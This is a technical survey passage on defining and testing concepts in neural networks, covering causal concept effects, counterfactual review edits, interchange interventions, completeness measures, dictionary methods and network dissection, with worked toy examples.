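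Suppose a dataset contains 100 horizontal bars, 90 red and 10 green, and 100 vertical bars, 10 red and 90 green. A network outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one. Its average output is 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green bars, so red seems to raise the output by 0.8. But repainting a bar never changes its output, so the causal concept effect of colour is 0. Orientation is a confounder because it determines the output and is correlated with colour.

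When Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars with this 90/10 split, it did learn to ignore colour. Testing with a concept activation vector nevertheless gave colour the maximum class score of 1.0. With more extreme splits, networks began to use colour:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference in average output | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from altered real pictures |
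|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The last two columns are for cases where we can't repaint the bars. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept's value as one of its inputs, so it can draw two pictures that should differ only in that concept. These pairs gave good estimates. Using the generator to alter a real picture worked much worse, and missed nearly all of the effect in the last row.

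A generator can also learn the confounding in its training pictures, for example by adding a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect on the class score, and that changing a meaningless concept assigned at random has almost none. An estimate that fails either check is probably wrong, though passing both does not rule out an error.

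The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts. Painting a green bar red also stops it being green. Goyal and colleagues therefore compare pairs of values for concepts like colour, so they measure the effect of red instead of green, not of red by itself.

### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

People can edit text by hand, so interventions on reviews don't need a generator. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 real reviews of 1,084 restaurants as if one aspect of the visit had been different. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. For example, a worker might turn a complaint about the soup into praise, or delete it, while keeping the remarks about the waiter.

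The edits and the original reviews came to 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. Two versions of a review that differ in one aspect are like a counterfactual word pair such as "king" and "queen", but longer.

The effect of an aspect on a network is the network's output for one version minus its output for the other, averaged over many pairs. Abraham and colleagues measured this effect on BERT, a language model they had trained to predict the star rating, and on the ratings people gave.

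| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the concepts' effects on BERT's ratings and on people's ratings as well aligned. That is fair for food and noise, but service affected BERT's ratings about 45% more than people's.

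The benchmark's main purpose is to test how well explanation methods predict the change in a network's output when a review is edited. Abraham and colleagues compared six methods, including concept activation vectors, with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review whose aspects match those of the edited text, and uses the difference between the network's outputs for that review and the original as its prediction. Most of the methods did worse than the baseline. One that removes a concept from the activations tied with it at predicting the direction of the change, but not its size.

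The comparison wasn't equal, because the baseline received the aspect's new value and concept activation vectors did not. But this can't fully explain why they did worse, since another method that received the new value also lost to the baseline. That method compared the average outputs for reviews with the old value and reviews with the new one. It gives every review the same estimate and doesn't adjust for confounding, such as a tendency for people who liked the food to have liked the service too.

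The edits were also quite large, with sizes clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means no change. Two versions may therefore differ in length or style as well as in the intended aspect, and the measured effect includes the network's response to any unintended differences.

### When one concept changes another

Goyal and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed, but changing one concept in the world often changes others. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* allows for this by combining three parts: a causal model of how the concepts affect each other, a mapping from concepts to input data, and the network to be explained. It measures a concept's importance by its probability of sufficiency,

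P(*ŷ* would be 1 under do(*C* = 1) | *C* = 0 and *ŷ* = 0),

where *ŷ* is the network's prediction. This is the probability that adding the concept would produce the prediction, in cases where both are absent.

Suppose a network that labels portraits "retired" gives that label to none of 100 portraits of young, brown-haired people. If the causal model includes the fact that age turns hair grey, setting "over 70" to 1 changes the face and usually the hair, and the network might then label 60 of the portraits "retired". With the hair kept brown, it might label only 20. The 60 portraits show the effect of ageing, while the 20 show the effect of age apart from hair colour. If the label is explained only as "because of age", it is unclear which effect is meant.

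The answer depends on the causal model, and data about which concepts occur together usually fit more than one model. The framework can therefore compute the answer under every model that fits and report an interval. This shows the uncertainty, but someone still has to decide which concepts to include and which ones can affect others.

### Swapping activations between runs

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that a network's weights and activations fully account for its behaviour, but in a form that people can't understand. They compare this to the weather, which scientists describe by grouping countless small quantities into a few large ones. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a causal model with a few high-level variables faithfully simplifies a detailed one. On this account, a concept is one of the high-level variables, and researchers ask whether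 some part of the network plays the same causal role.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. A researcher suspects that it first computes the partial sum *S* = *x* + *y*, stores it at a location *L*, and then adds *z*. The test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at *L*. If the hypothesis is right, it stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
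2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), for which it would normally output 6, but replace the activation at *L* with the recorded one.
3. Make the same change in the high-level model, by setting *S* to 9 and keeping *z* = 3. The predicted output is 12.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

One match is not enough. If *L* stored *y* + *z* instead, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would add *x* = 1 and also output 12. Recording the activation from (4, 5, 9) instead separates the two hypotheses:

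| What *L* stores | Output with activation from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activation from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* | 9 | 9 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The hypothesis holds exactly only if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers therefore test a sample of pairs and report the share for which the outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

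A probe can succeed at a location that the rest of the network never uses, but the test fails there. The test is also stricter than Freiesleben's functional condition, because it requires the output to change to the predicted value, not just to change.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained difficult combinations of "every", "no" and "not every". A BERT model got 88% right and an older kind of network got 46%. The high-level model worked out how matching phrases in the two sentences were related, then combined the results step by step. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed this structure, but gave no evidence that the other network did.

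### When the mapping does the work

A network needn't store a variable in a separate set of units. Researchers therefore often look for an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs, then convert the result back to the original coordinates. Distributed Alignment Search is one such method. It uses the intended effect on the output to find a direction, and it normally allows only linear maps.

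The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, without linearity or a similar restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and output an activation that produces the required result. For example, the same adding network would match both an algorithm that starts with *x* + *y* and one that starts with *y* + *z*.

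The researchers also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". They tried to match the algorithm, which had one variable for the order of the names, to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

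Flexible maps also removed apparent differences between layers. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the information. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly at every layer. The match for one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, possibly because the maps weren't powerful enough, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can match any algorithm in practice.

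One reply is to allow only linear maps. The proof doesn't apply to them, and in the 410-million-parameter model their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. But this restriction assumes that the concept is linearly encoded, so a failure could mean either that the concept is absent or that it is encoded nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task themselves.

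Another reply is to require that the match generalise. The non-linear map failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, so it had apparently learned something about particular names and not about their order. This requirement rules out the worst cases without assuming anything about how the network encodes concepts. However, the test inputs must really differ from the training inputs, because the same kind of map did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. A further safeguard would be to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it matches the algorithm just as well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

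### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What the researcher does | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
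|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Intervention | Replaces the activation and measures refusals over many prompts | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses, under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | Asks what change would have caused a refusal for one prompt the model answered | This change would have caused a refusal in that case | The same change works for other prompts |

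For the zebra classifier, a probe supports the claim that stripes can be read from a given layer, and a causal concept effect supports the claim that stripes raise the zebra score on average. An average effect can't establish a counterfactual claim about a single case, such as that a particular photograph would not have been called a zebra without its stripes. If stripes raise the score in half the photographs and lower it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero even though stripes change the score in every photograph.

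Counterfactuals are easier to test in networks than in most systems, because a researcher can rerun the same input with one activation changed. A doctor, for example, cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when swapping activations answers a counterfactual question.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This is a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads words like "encodes", which they treat as a strong causal claim but many researchers use loosely.

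A successful intervention on a concept doesn't show that the concept is necessary. Suppose a network labels a picture "ship" as long as its activation contains either "harbour" or "sail". Erasing either one leaves the label unchanged, so a researcher who tests concepts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when everything else is erased, here {harbour} and {sail}, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it, here {harbour, sail}.

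Thirty concepts produce over a billion combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. They acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter others, as happened when Lovering and Pavlick flattened more than one direction.

### Concepts that are hard to set

"Professional tone" is difficult to treat as a causal variable because it consists of several other features. Suppose a network scores job applications, and a researcher wants to know whether a professional tone raises the score. One editor corrects the spelling and removes the slang, which raises the score by 0.3. Another adds a formal greeting and longer sentences, which raises it by 0.05. Both edits make the application's tone more professional, so setting the tone to "professional" has no single effect on the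 score.

Goyal and colleagues give a similar example about the effect of the concept "male" on a network that recognises doctors. They suggest that the ideal intervention would replace each male doctor with a female doctor dressed and positioned in the same way. This intervention keeps clothes and posture the same but leaves open what happens to hair and height, and different choices could give different effects.

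More data won't separate a concept from another that always changes with it. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, a method can recover only the combination. The same goes for tone and spelling if every professional letter in the data is correctly spelled. A researcher could separate the two by writing badly spelled formal letters, but some readers would say such letters aren't professional.

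Intervening inside the network raises the same problem. A researcher could take an activation the network produces for a professional letter and insert it while the network processes a casual one, but she needs a high-level model that predicts the resulting score. For the adding network, arithmetic predicts the output. For tone, she would first have to specify how much it should change the score of a letter with weak qualifications, and whether it should change the score of one with strong qualifications by the same amount.

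She can still measure narrower variables, such as spelling, contractions and greetings, since an editor can change each in a repeatable way. She could also have many editors make the letters more professional, then report the range of effects along with the average. In the example, the effects of the two edits differ by a factor of six, so an average of 0.175 would describe neither.

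## One concept tested under every definition

The definitions can disagree about a concept as simple as "striped", even in a network small enough to work out by hand. One example uses the two-unit layer that places tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the corners of a square, with equal numbers of photographs of each. If the network's score for "big cat" is the first unit's output, *z*₁, and it answers "yes" when the score is positive, it classifies every photograph correctly. The second unit's output, *z*₂, happens to be negative for lions and zebras, the two animals that live on the African savannah.

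| Animal | Activation (*z*₁, *z*₂) | Striped? | Output | Output after flipping *z*₁ | Output after flipping *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Looking for stripes

As a set of examples, "striped" is perfectly well defined. Tigers and zebras are in the set, and lions and cows are not.

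The concept "striped" fails when defined as a direction. Replacing *z* with −*z* swaps tigers with zebras and lions with cows, so the weights *w* and −*w* fit the labels equally well. The usual training losses are convex, so the point halfway between two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. Halfway between *w* and −*w* is zero, so the best probe gives every animal a probability of 0.5, whatever its activation. Subtracting the average plain activation from the average striped one doesn't give a direction either, because both averages are (0, 0).

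The most accurate straight line gets 75% by separating one corner from the other three, for example by calling tigers striped and everything else plain. All four corners work equally well, but the resulting vectors point in four different directions. Two of them have a positive first coordinate and give the class "big cat" a score of 1 on Kim and colleagues' test, while the other two give it a score of 0. With real photographs, random variation in the sample would determine which vector is found, so over many retrainings the average score would be near 0.5 and the concept would fail the test.

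"Striped" counts as a concept when concepts are defined as regions, because two flat boundaries mark out a diagonal strip that contains only tigers and zebras. Crabbé and van der Schaar's score for the importance of "striped" to "big cat" is 0.5, because half of the big cats lie in the strip. The score for animals that aren't big cats is also 0.5.

If a concept is a named attribute, whether "striped" qualifies depends on where its detector is. A bottleneck model trained from the pixels could learn a "striped" unit, because training can shape its layers to compute one, but a model that computes its attribute scores as weighted sums of these two units could not.

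Someone might instead look for a single unit that matches the concept. The first unit is positive for tigers and lions, while the striped animals are tigers and zebras. This unit carries no information about stripes, since half the animals are striped whether it is positive or negative. It still overlaps with the concept by intersection over union, a common measure that divides the number of photographs in both groups by the number in at least one of them. The overlap is 1/3, and much smaller overlaps count as matches in network dissection. A unit that was positive for every photograph would have a higher overlap of 1/2.

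The causal effect of stripes is undefined until someone specifies how to remove them. Flipping *z*₁ turns a tiger's activation into a cow's and changes the output from 1 to 0. Flipping *z*₂ turns the tiger's activation into a lion's and leaves the output at 1. Both flips set "striped" to 0, since neither cows nor lions are striped. The average effect over all four animals is zero either way, because flipping *z*₂ never changes the output, and flipping *z*₁ changes it for every animal but the changes cancel.

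Swapping activations between runs doesn't settle the question. Let *s* = *z*₁*z*₂, which is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. If the researcher rewrites each activation as (*s*, *z*₂) and swaps only *s*, the outputs perfectly match the hypothesis that a big cat is an animal that either has stripes or lives on the savannah, but not both. If she rewrites it as (*s*, *z*₁) instead, swapping *s* never changes the output, which perfectly matches the hypothesis that the network ignores stripes. Neither rewriting is linear, so a method restricted to linear maps would find neither.

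### Which methods each definition permits

The definition of a concept determines what a researcher has to provide and how much they can conclude from a positive result. The last row covers concepts that a method finds without labels.

| Definition | What the user supplies | Methods it permits | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of examples | Examples and counterexamples | Any trained detector | The detector separates the two sets, including new members | Which of the properties that fit the sets it detects |
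| Named attribute | A list of names, and labels for each | Bottleneck models, correcting scores by hand | The scores agree with the labels | That a score carries only what its name implies |
| Direction or subspace | Examples or word pairs, and a layer | Linear probes, concept activation vectors, steering | A weighted sum detects the concept, or a step along the direction changes the output | That the same direction does both |
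| Region or curved surface | Examples, and a limit on how complicated the region may be | Kernel classifiers, clustering, groups of neurons | Members lie apart from non-members | That the network uses the region |
| Causal variable | A way to set the variable, and a decision about what to hold fixed | Edited inputs, interchange interventions | Setting the variable in this way changes the output | What happens if someone sets it in another way |
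| Cluster or dictionary item | The number of items and the constraints on them | *k*-means, matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders | The items rebuild the activations | That people would recognise the items or that the network relies on them |

### Completeness

All of these methods can test one concept at a time, and a concept can pass every test while explaining very little of what a network does. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore ask whether a whole set of concepts is enough to account for the network's predictions.

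They assume that each concept is a direction. An input's score for a concept is the dot product of its activation with that direction, with values below a threshold set to zero. A small trained network *g* turns the scores back into an activation, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from it. The completeness of the set is

η = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing),

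where "best" means over all choices of *g*. If a network is right 90% of the time, guessing gives 50%, and the concept scores allow 86%, then η = 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

"Striped" has no direction in the four clusters, but the formula also works with yes-or-no labels as the scores. "Striped" alone has a completeness of 0, because knowing that an animal is striped doesn't help to guess whether it is a big cat. "Savannah" alone also gets 0. Together they get 1, since a big cat here is an animal with exactly one of the two properties. Yeh and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of *m* independent concepts are present. Any *m* − 1 of them have a completeness of 0, and all *m* together have 1.

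They use the example to argue that concept activation vectors can miss important concepts, because the method measures only the effect of a small step in one direction. This would happen with the four clusters if a different network used the score *z*₁*z*₂, so that its output depended only on stripes. For almost any vector *v*, a small step along it would raise the score for tigers and lower it for zebras, or the reverse. The class score would be 0.5, as if stripes had no effect.

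Completeness has the opposite weakness. The set {striped, savannah} is complete for the original network, which reads only *z*₁. A complete set contains enough information to recover the network's predictions, but the network may compute them differently.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each concept gets the average increase in completeness from adding it, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. "Striped" and "savannah" get 1/2 each. If someone adds "big cat" to the list, it gets 2/3 and the other two drop to 1/6 each, although the network has not changed.

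In a test on film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was 90% accurate. Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the reviews. Phrases like "wasting my time" lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while milder complaints, with words such as "not" and "even", lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept got slightly more credit, 0.306 against 0.280. They suggest that it helps with reviews that are only weakly negative. That is plausible, and it means the credit doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect on the output.

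The score also depends on how powerful *g* is. In the experiments, *g* had 500 hidden units, so it could perform a good deal of computation not captured by the list of concepts.

### Concepts as items in a dictionary

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, try to bring the methods that discover concepts under one definition. They collect the activations for many inputs as the rows of a matrix *A* and look for matrices *U* and *V* such that

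*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ.

Each column of *V* is a concept, and together the columns form a dictionary. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one input contains. A concept is thus a vector, and an activation is a weighted sum of concepts. The methods differ only in the constraints they place on *U* and *V*, which determine what each method finds in the four clusters.

| Method | Constraint | What it finds |
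|---|---|---|
| *k*-means | Each activation uses exactly one item | With four items, the four animals; with two, either big cats and the rest or savannah animals and the rest |
| Principal component analysis | The items are perpendicular | Any two perpendicular directions, all equally good |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No item or weight contains a negative number | Nothing, because these activations contain negative numbers |
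| Sparse autoencoder | Only a few items are active at once | With four items and one active at a time, the four animals |

None of them returns "striped" as an item. For *k*-means, grouping the animals by stripes is the worst way to split them into two pairs, because both groups would have their centre at (0, 0) and the fit would be no better than with a single group.

The constraints matter on real data too. On one image network, principal component analysis rebuilt the activations most accurately, but its concepts changed the most when Fel and colleagues extracted them again from other subsets of the pictures. It can also miss a concept that every example shares, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs, because it finds directions in which the activations vary. *k*-means assigns each activation to a single concept, so it can't represent a combination of two. Fel and colleagues prefer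 non-negative factorisation as a compromise because it builds activations only by adding parts.

They treat importance as a separate step. "Grass" may help rebuild the activation for a photograph of a St Bernard without affecting whether the network recognises the dog. They measure importance by applying the methods behind heat maps to the weights in *U* instead of to pixels.

Not all known concept-based methods fit this scheme, though Fel and colleagues say they do. For example, the diagonal strip that isolates the striped animals is not a vector and doesn't rebuild anything.

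Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extend the scheme to bottleneck models. In both kinds of method, they argue, the concepts are directions *d*₁, …, *d_k* with weights that are never negative, so the activations they can represent form a cone:

{α₁*d*₁ + … + α_k*d_k* : every α_i ≥ 0}.

On this view, supervised and unsupervised methods differ only in how they choose the cone. Researchers can then partly check a sparse autoencoder against human labels by testing whether its cone contains the directions of a bottleneck model's named concepts.

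An autoencoder can easily pass that test without any training. In one comparison, a trained autoencoder covered about 1% of the named directions, measured by squared length, and an untrained one with random items covered 91%. In a plane, for example, the cone of any three directions spaced 120° apart fills the whole plane, so they cover every possible concept. Rocchi and colleagues therefore combine coverage with other measures, such as how well the autoencoder's activations predict the bottleneck's scores. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, the trained autoencoder scored 0.76 and the untrained one 0.20.

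The comparison itself also has a problem, because a bottleneck model uses its directions to read scores from an activation, while an autoencoder uses its dictionary to rebuild the activation. The work on linear representations showed that the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it, so a named concept could be missing from the cone even if the autoencoder had found it.

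Some dictionaries treat concepts as points rather than directions, a distinction Bhalla and colleagues draw. An activation is then a weighted average of concepts and has to lie between them. If the four animals are the points, halfway between a tiger and a zebra is (0, 0), which is also halfway between a lion and a cow. Choosing a type of sparse autoencoder adds further assumptions. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), some designs rely on a flat boundary separating each concept from the rest, others rely on concepts differing in angle, and a design can miss concepts that don't fit. "Striped" fits neither assumption, since no flat boundary isolates it and its two clusters lie in opposite directions.

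### A guarantee that doesn't depend on directions

The framework of Kůr and colleagues makes weaker assumptions, since a concept's representation inside the network need not be a direction. To say anything about a set of concepts, however, the framework needs a decoder, which is a function that rebuilds the activation from the concepts' representations. The decoder can be non-linear. Their main result is

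completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between an activation and its rebuilt version. The fidelity error is the typical change in the network's output when it receives the rebuilt version. The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept representations could achieve. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, it compares predictions with the network's own outputs rather than the correct labels. *L* is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference.

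If the decoder is given only "striped", its best guess for every animal in the four clusters is (0, 0). This guess is √2 away from each animal and makes the score wrong by 1. No function of "striped" can do better, and *L* = 1 here, so the result is 1 ≤ 1 ≤ √2. If the concept representations are *s* and *z*₂, the decoder can compute *z*₁ = *s* · *z*₂ exactly, and all three errors are zero.

Even when the errors are zero, we still don't know how much each concept contributes. For a tiger, *s* = 1, *z*₂ = 1 and the score is 1. One common rule starts with every concept at zero and adds each one on its own, which gives each a contribution of 0, because 1 × 0 = 0. Another starts with the full representation and removes each concept on its own, which gives each a contribution of 1. The contributions add up to 0 under the first rule and 2 under the second, so neither total matches the score. Kůr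 and colleagues prove that the rules agree, and that the contributions add up to the rebuilt score, when that score is a weighted sum of the concept representations plus a constant. They also give a bound on the error for other cases, but in their tests with a non-linear decoder the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

The guarantees don't apply directly to concept activation vectors or regions, which have no decoder. They also don't cover what the concepts mean, which Kůr and colleagues leave to separate evaluation. For example, if each unit in a layer is treated as a concept, the units reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the completeness error is zero even if nobody can interpret any of them.

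## Neurons and concepts

A network trained only to classify scenes can develop an airplane detector. Räz cites an example from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), who describe in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* a single unit, number 150 in a late layer, that detects airplanes. Calling this unit the network's airplane concept is a stronger claim than calling it a detector.

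Neuroscientists have argued about similar claims for decades, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts. Some think a single brain cell can stand for one person or object, a view nicknamed the "grandmother cell" theory. Researchers have recorded human cells that fired selectively for particular people, such as Jennifer Aniston. Other neuroscientists think many cells carry the information jointly.

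### Network dissection

Much of the evidence for concept units in image networks comes from network dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. It labels each unit as follows:

1. Take a collection of pictures in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues used Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects.
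2. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
4. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold.
5. Compare this active area with the marked area for each concept.
6. Label the unit with the best-matching concept, provided the match is above 0.04.

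The measure of the match is again intersection over union, this time counted in pixels instead of photographs:

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where *M* is the unit's active area in a picture, *L* is the area marked with the concept, and the sums run over the pictures. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, airplanes cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both areas, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25.

Crowd workers checked the method's labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, but only for units that people had found interpretable. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people, because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

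Network dissection is now mainly of historical interest, though people still cite its original results as evidence that units represent concepts. By 2020, Bau and colleagues had replaced the hand-marked areas with the output of another network. Researchers have since turned to free-text descriptions of units and to sparse autoencoders, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) calls the dominant remedy for units with mixed meanings.

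### How good the matches are

Freiesleben objects that a cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that even the best examples reach only about 0.3. Both figures are correct. Bau, Zhou and colleagues display 30 units on the *Network Dissection* website, with overlaps from 0.058 to 0.293. Freiesleben's complaint that they don't explain the cut-off is slightly unfair, because they report that changing it affects the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This stable ranking is a good reason to use 0.04 for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify calling any particular unit an airplane detector.

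What a given overlap means depends on how much of the pictures the concept covers. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and an unrelated concept covers a share *p* of them. By chance they have 0.005*p* of the pixels in common, so the expected IoU is

0.005*p* / (0.005 + *p* − 0.005*p*),

which is never above 0.005. A match of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the chance level. But the active area is so small that even a unit that is active only on a common concept can't score highly.

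| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU expected by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active area that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.0048 | 0.04 | 100% |

The method can label a unit with a rare concept even when 92% of the unit's active area is outside that concept, but it labels a unit with a very common concept only if the unit is active nowhere else. The chance level is also somewhat too low in practice, because the method tries 1,197 concepts and keeps the best.

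Unit 150 has an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes. Bau and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet, a different collection, where its balanced accuracy was 85.6%. This is the average of the share of airplane pictures it accepts and the share of other pictures it rejects. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the two shares are equal and we take one picture from each class, the unit will accept about two pictures of airplanes and 144 pictures of other things. The unit is more active for airplanes, but at this threshold its activity is poor evidence that a picture contains one.

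Freiesleben also says that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, a deeper network, match any concept. That seems to be wrong. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba count 774 object detectors among the 2,048 units (38%) in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes. These detectors share only 84 labels, about nine units per label, and "airplane" is the most frequent. This fits Freiesleben's figure of up to 37 airplane units, though Zhou and colleagues don't state that number in their text. If dozens of units match "airplane", no single one of them can be the network's airplane concept.

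### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested whether units match concepts only because almost any direction in activation space would. They randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new axis was a weighted sum of all the units. The new axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did.

If one of a layer's 256 units detects airplanes, a random rotation typically gives that unit a weight of only about 1/16 in each new axis, and the other 255 units dominate. If airplanes were already spread randomly across the units, the rotation would make no difference on average. The rotation destroys no information. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained a network's later layers in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. So concepts line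 up with units much more often than with random directions, even though both sets of axes contain the same information. This alignment is the best evidence that units are a natural place to look for concepts.

Many layers replace each unit's negative values with zero. This treats the units' own axes differently from all others, which could explain why training aligns concepts with them. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) argues that a network is very unlikely to settle on meaningful axes, because any set of perpendicular axes is as good as any other for computation. That argument would hold if layers only added and scaled their inputs, without setting negative values to zero.

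Random directions are a weak baseline, however, and a probe might find a direction that matches airplanes better than any unit does. The alignment between units and concepts also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of concepts that units matched, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%, so a network can evidently do the task equally well with fewer concept units.

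### Removing units

None of this shows that the network uses its airplane units to make predictions. Freiesleben considers the accuracy losses from removing units too small, at about 8% on average and 50% in one case. These losses come from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), where removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on "waterfall" by 50%. The paper's text doesn't give the 8% figure. It reports that, for more than half of the units in one layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 percentage points.

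Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. These were the largest drops among 365 classes, so chance may explain part of them, but removing random directions did less damage. Using only a unit's overlap with each concept, Zhou and colleagues also correctly predicted which class its removal would harm most 39% of the time, which is hard to explain if the labels are unrelated to what the units do.

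Removing several units does much more damage. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 of 512 units that mattered most to a scene, the network's accuracy at telling that scene from others fell to 53.0% on average (guessing gives 50%). Removing the other 492 and keeping those 20 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. This makes it less plausible that a network could lose all 37 airplane units with little damage, as Freiesleben expects, but it doesn't test that claim, because Bau and colleagues chose units for their importance to a scene, and such units can detect different concepts. The top four for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

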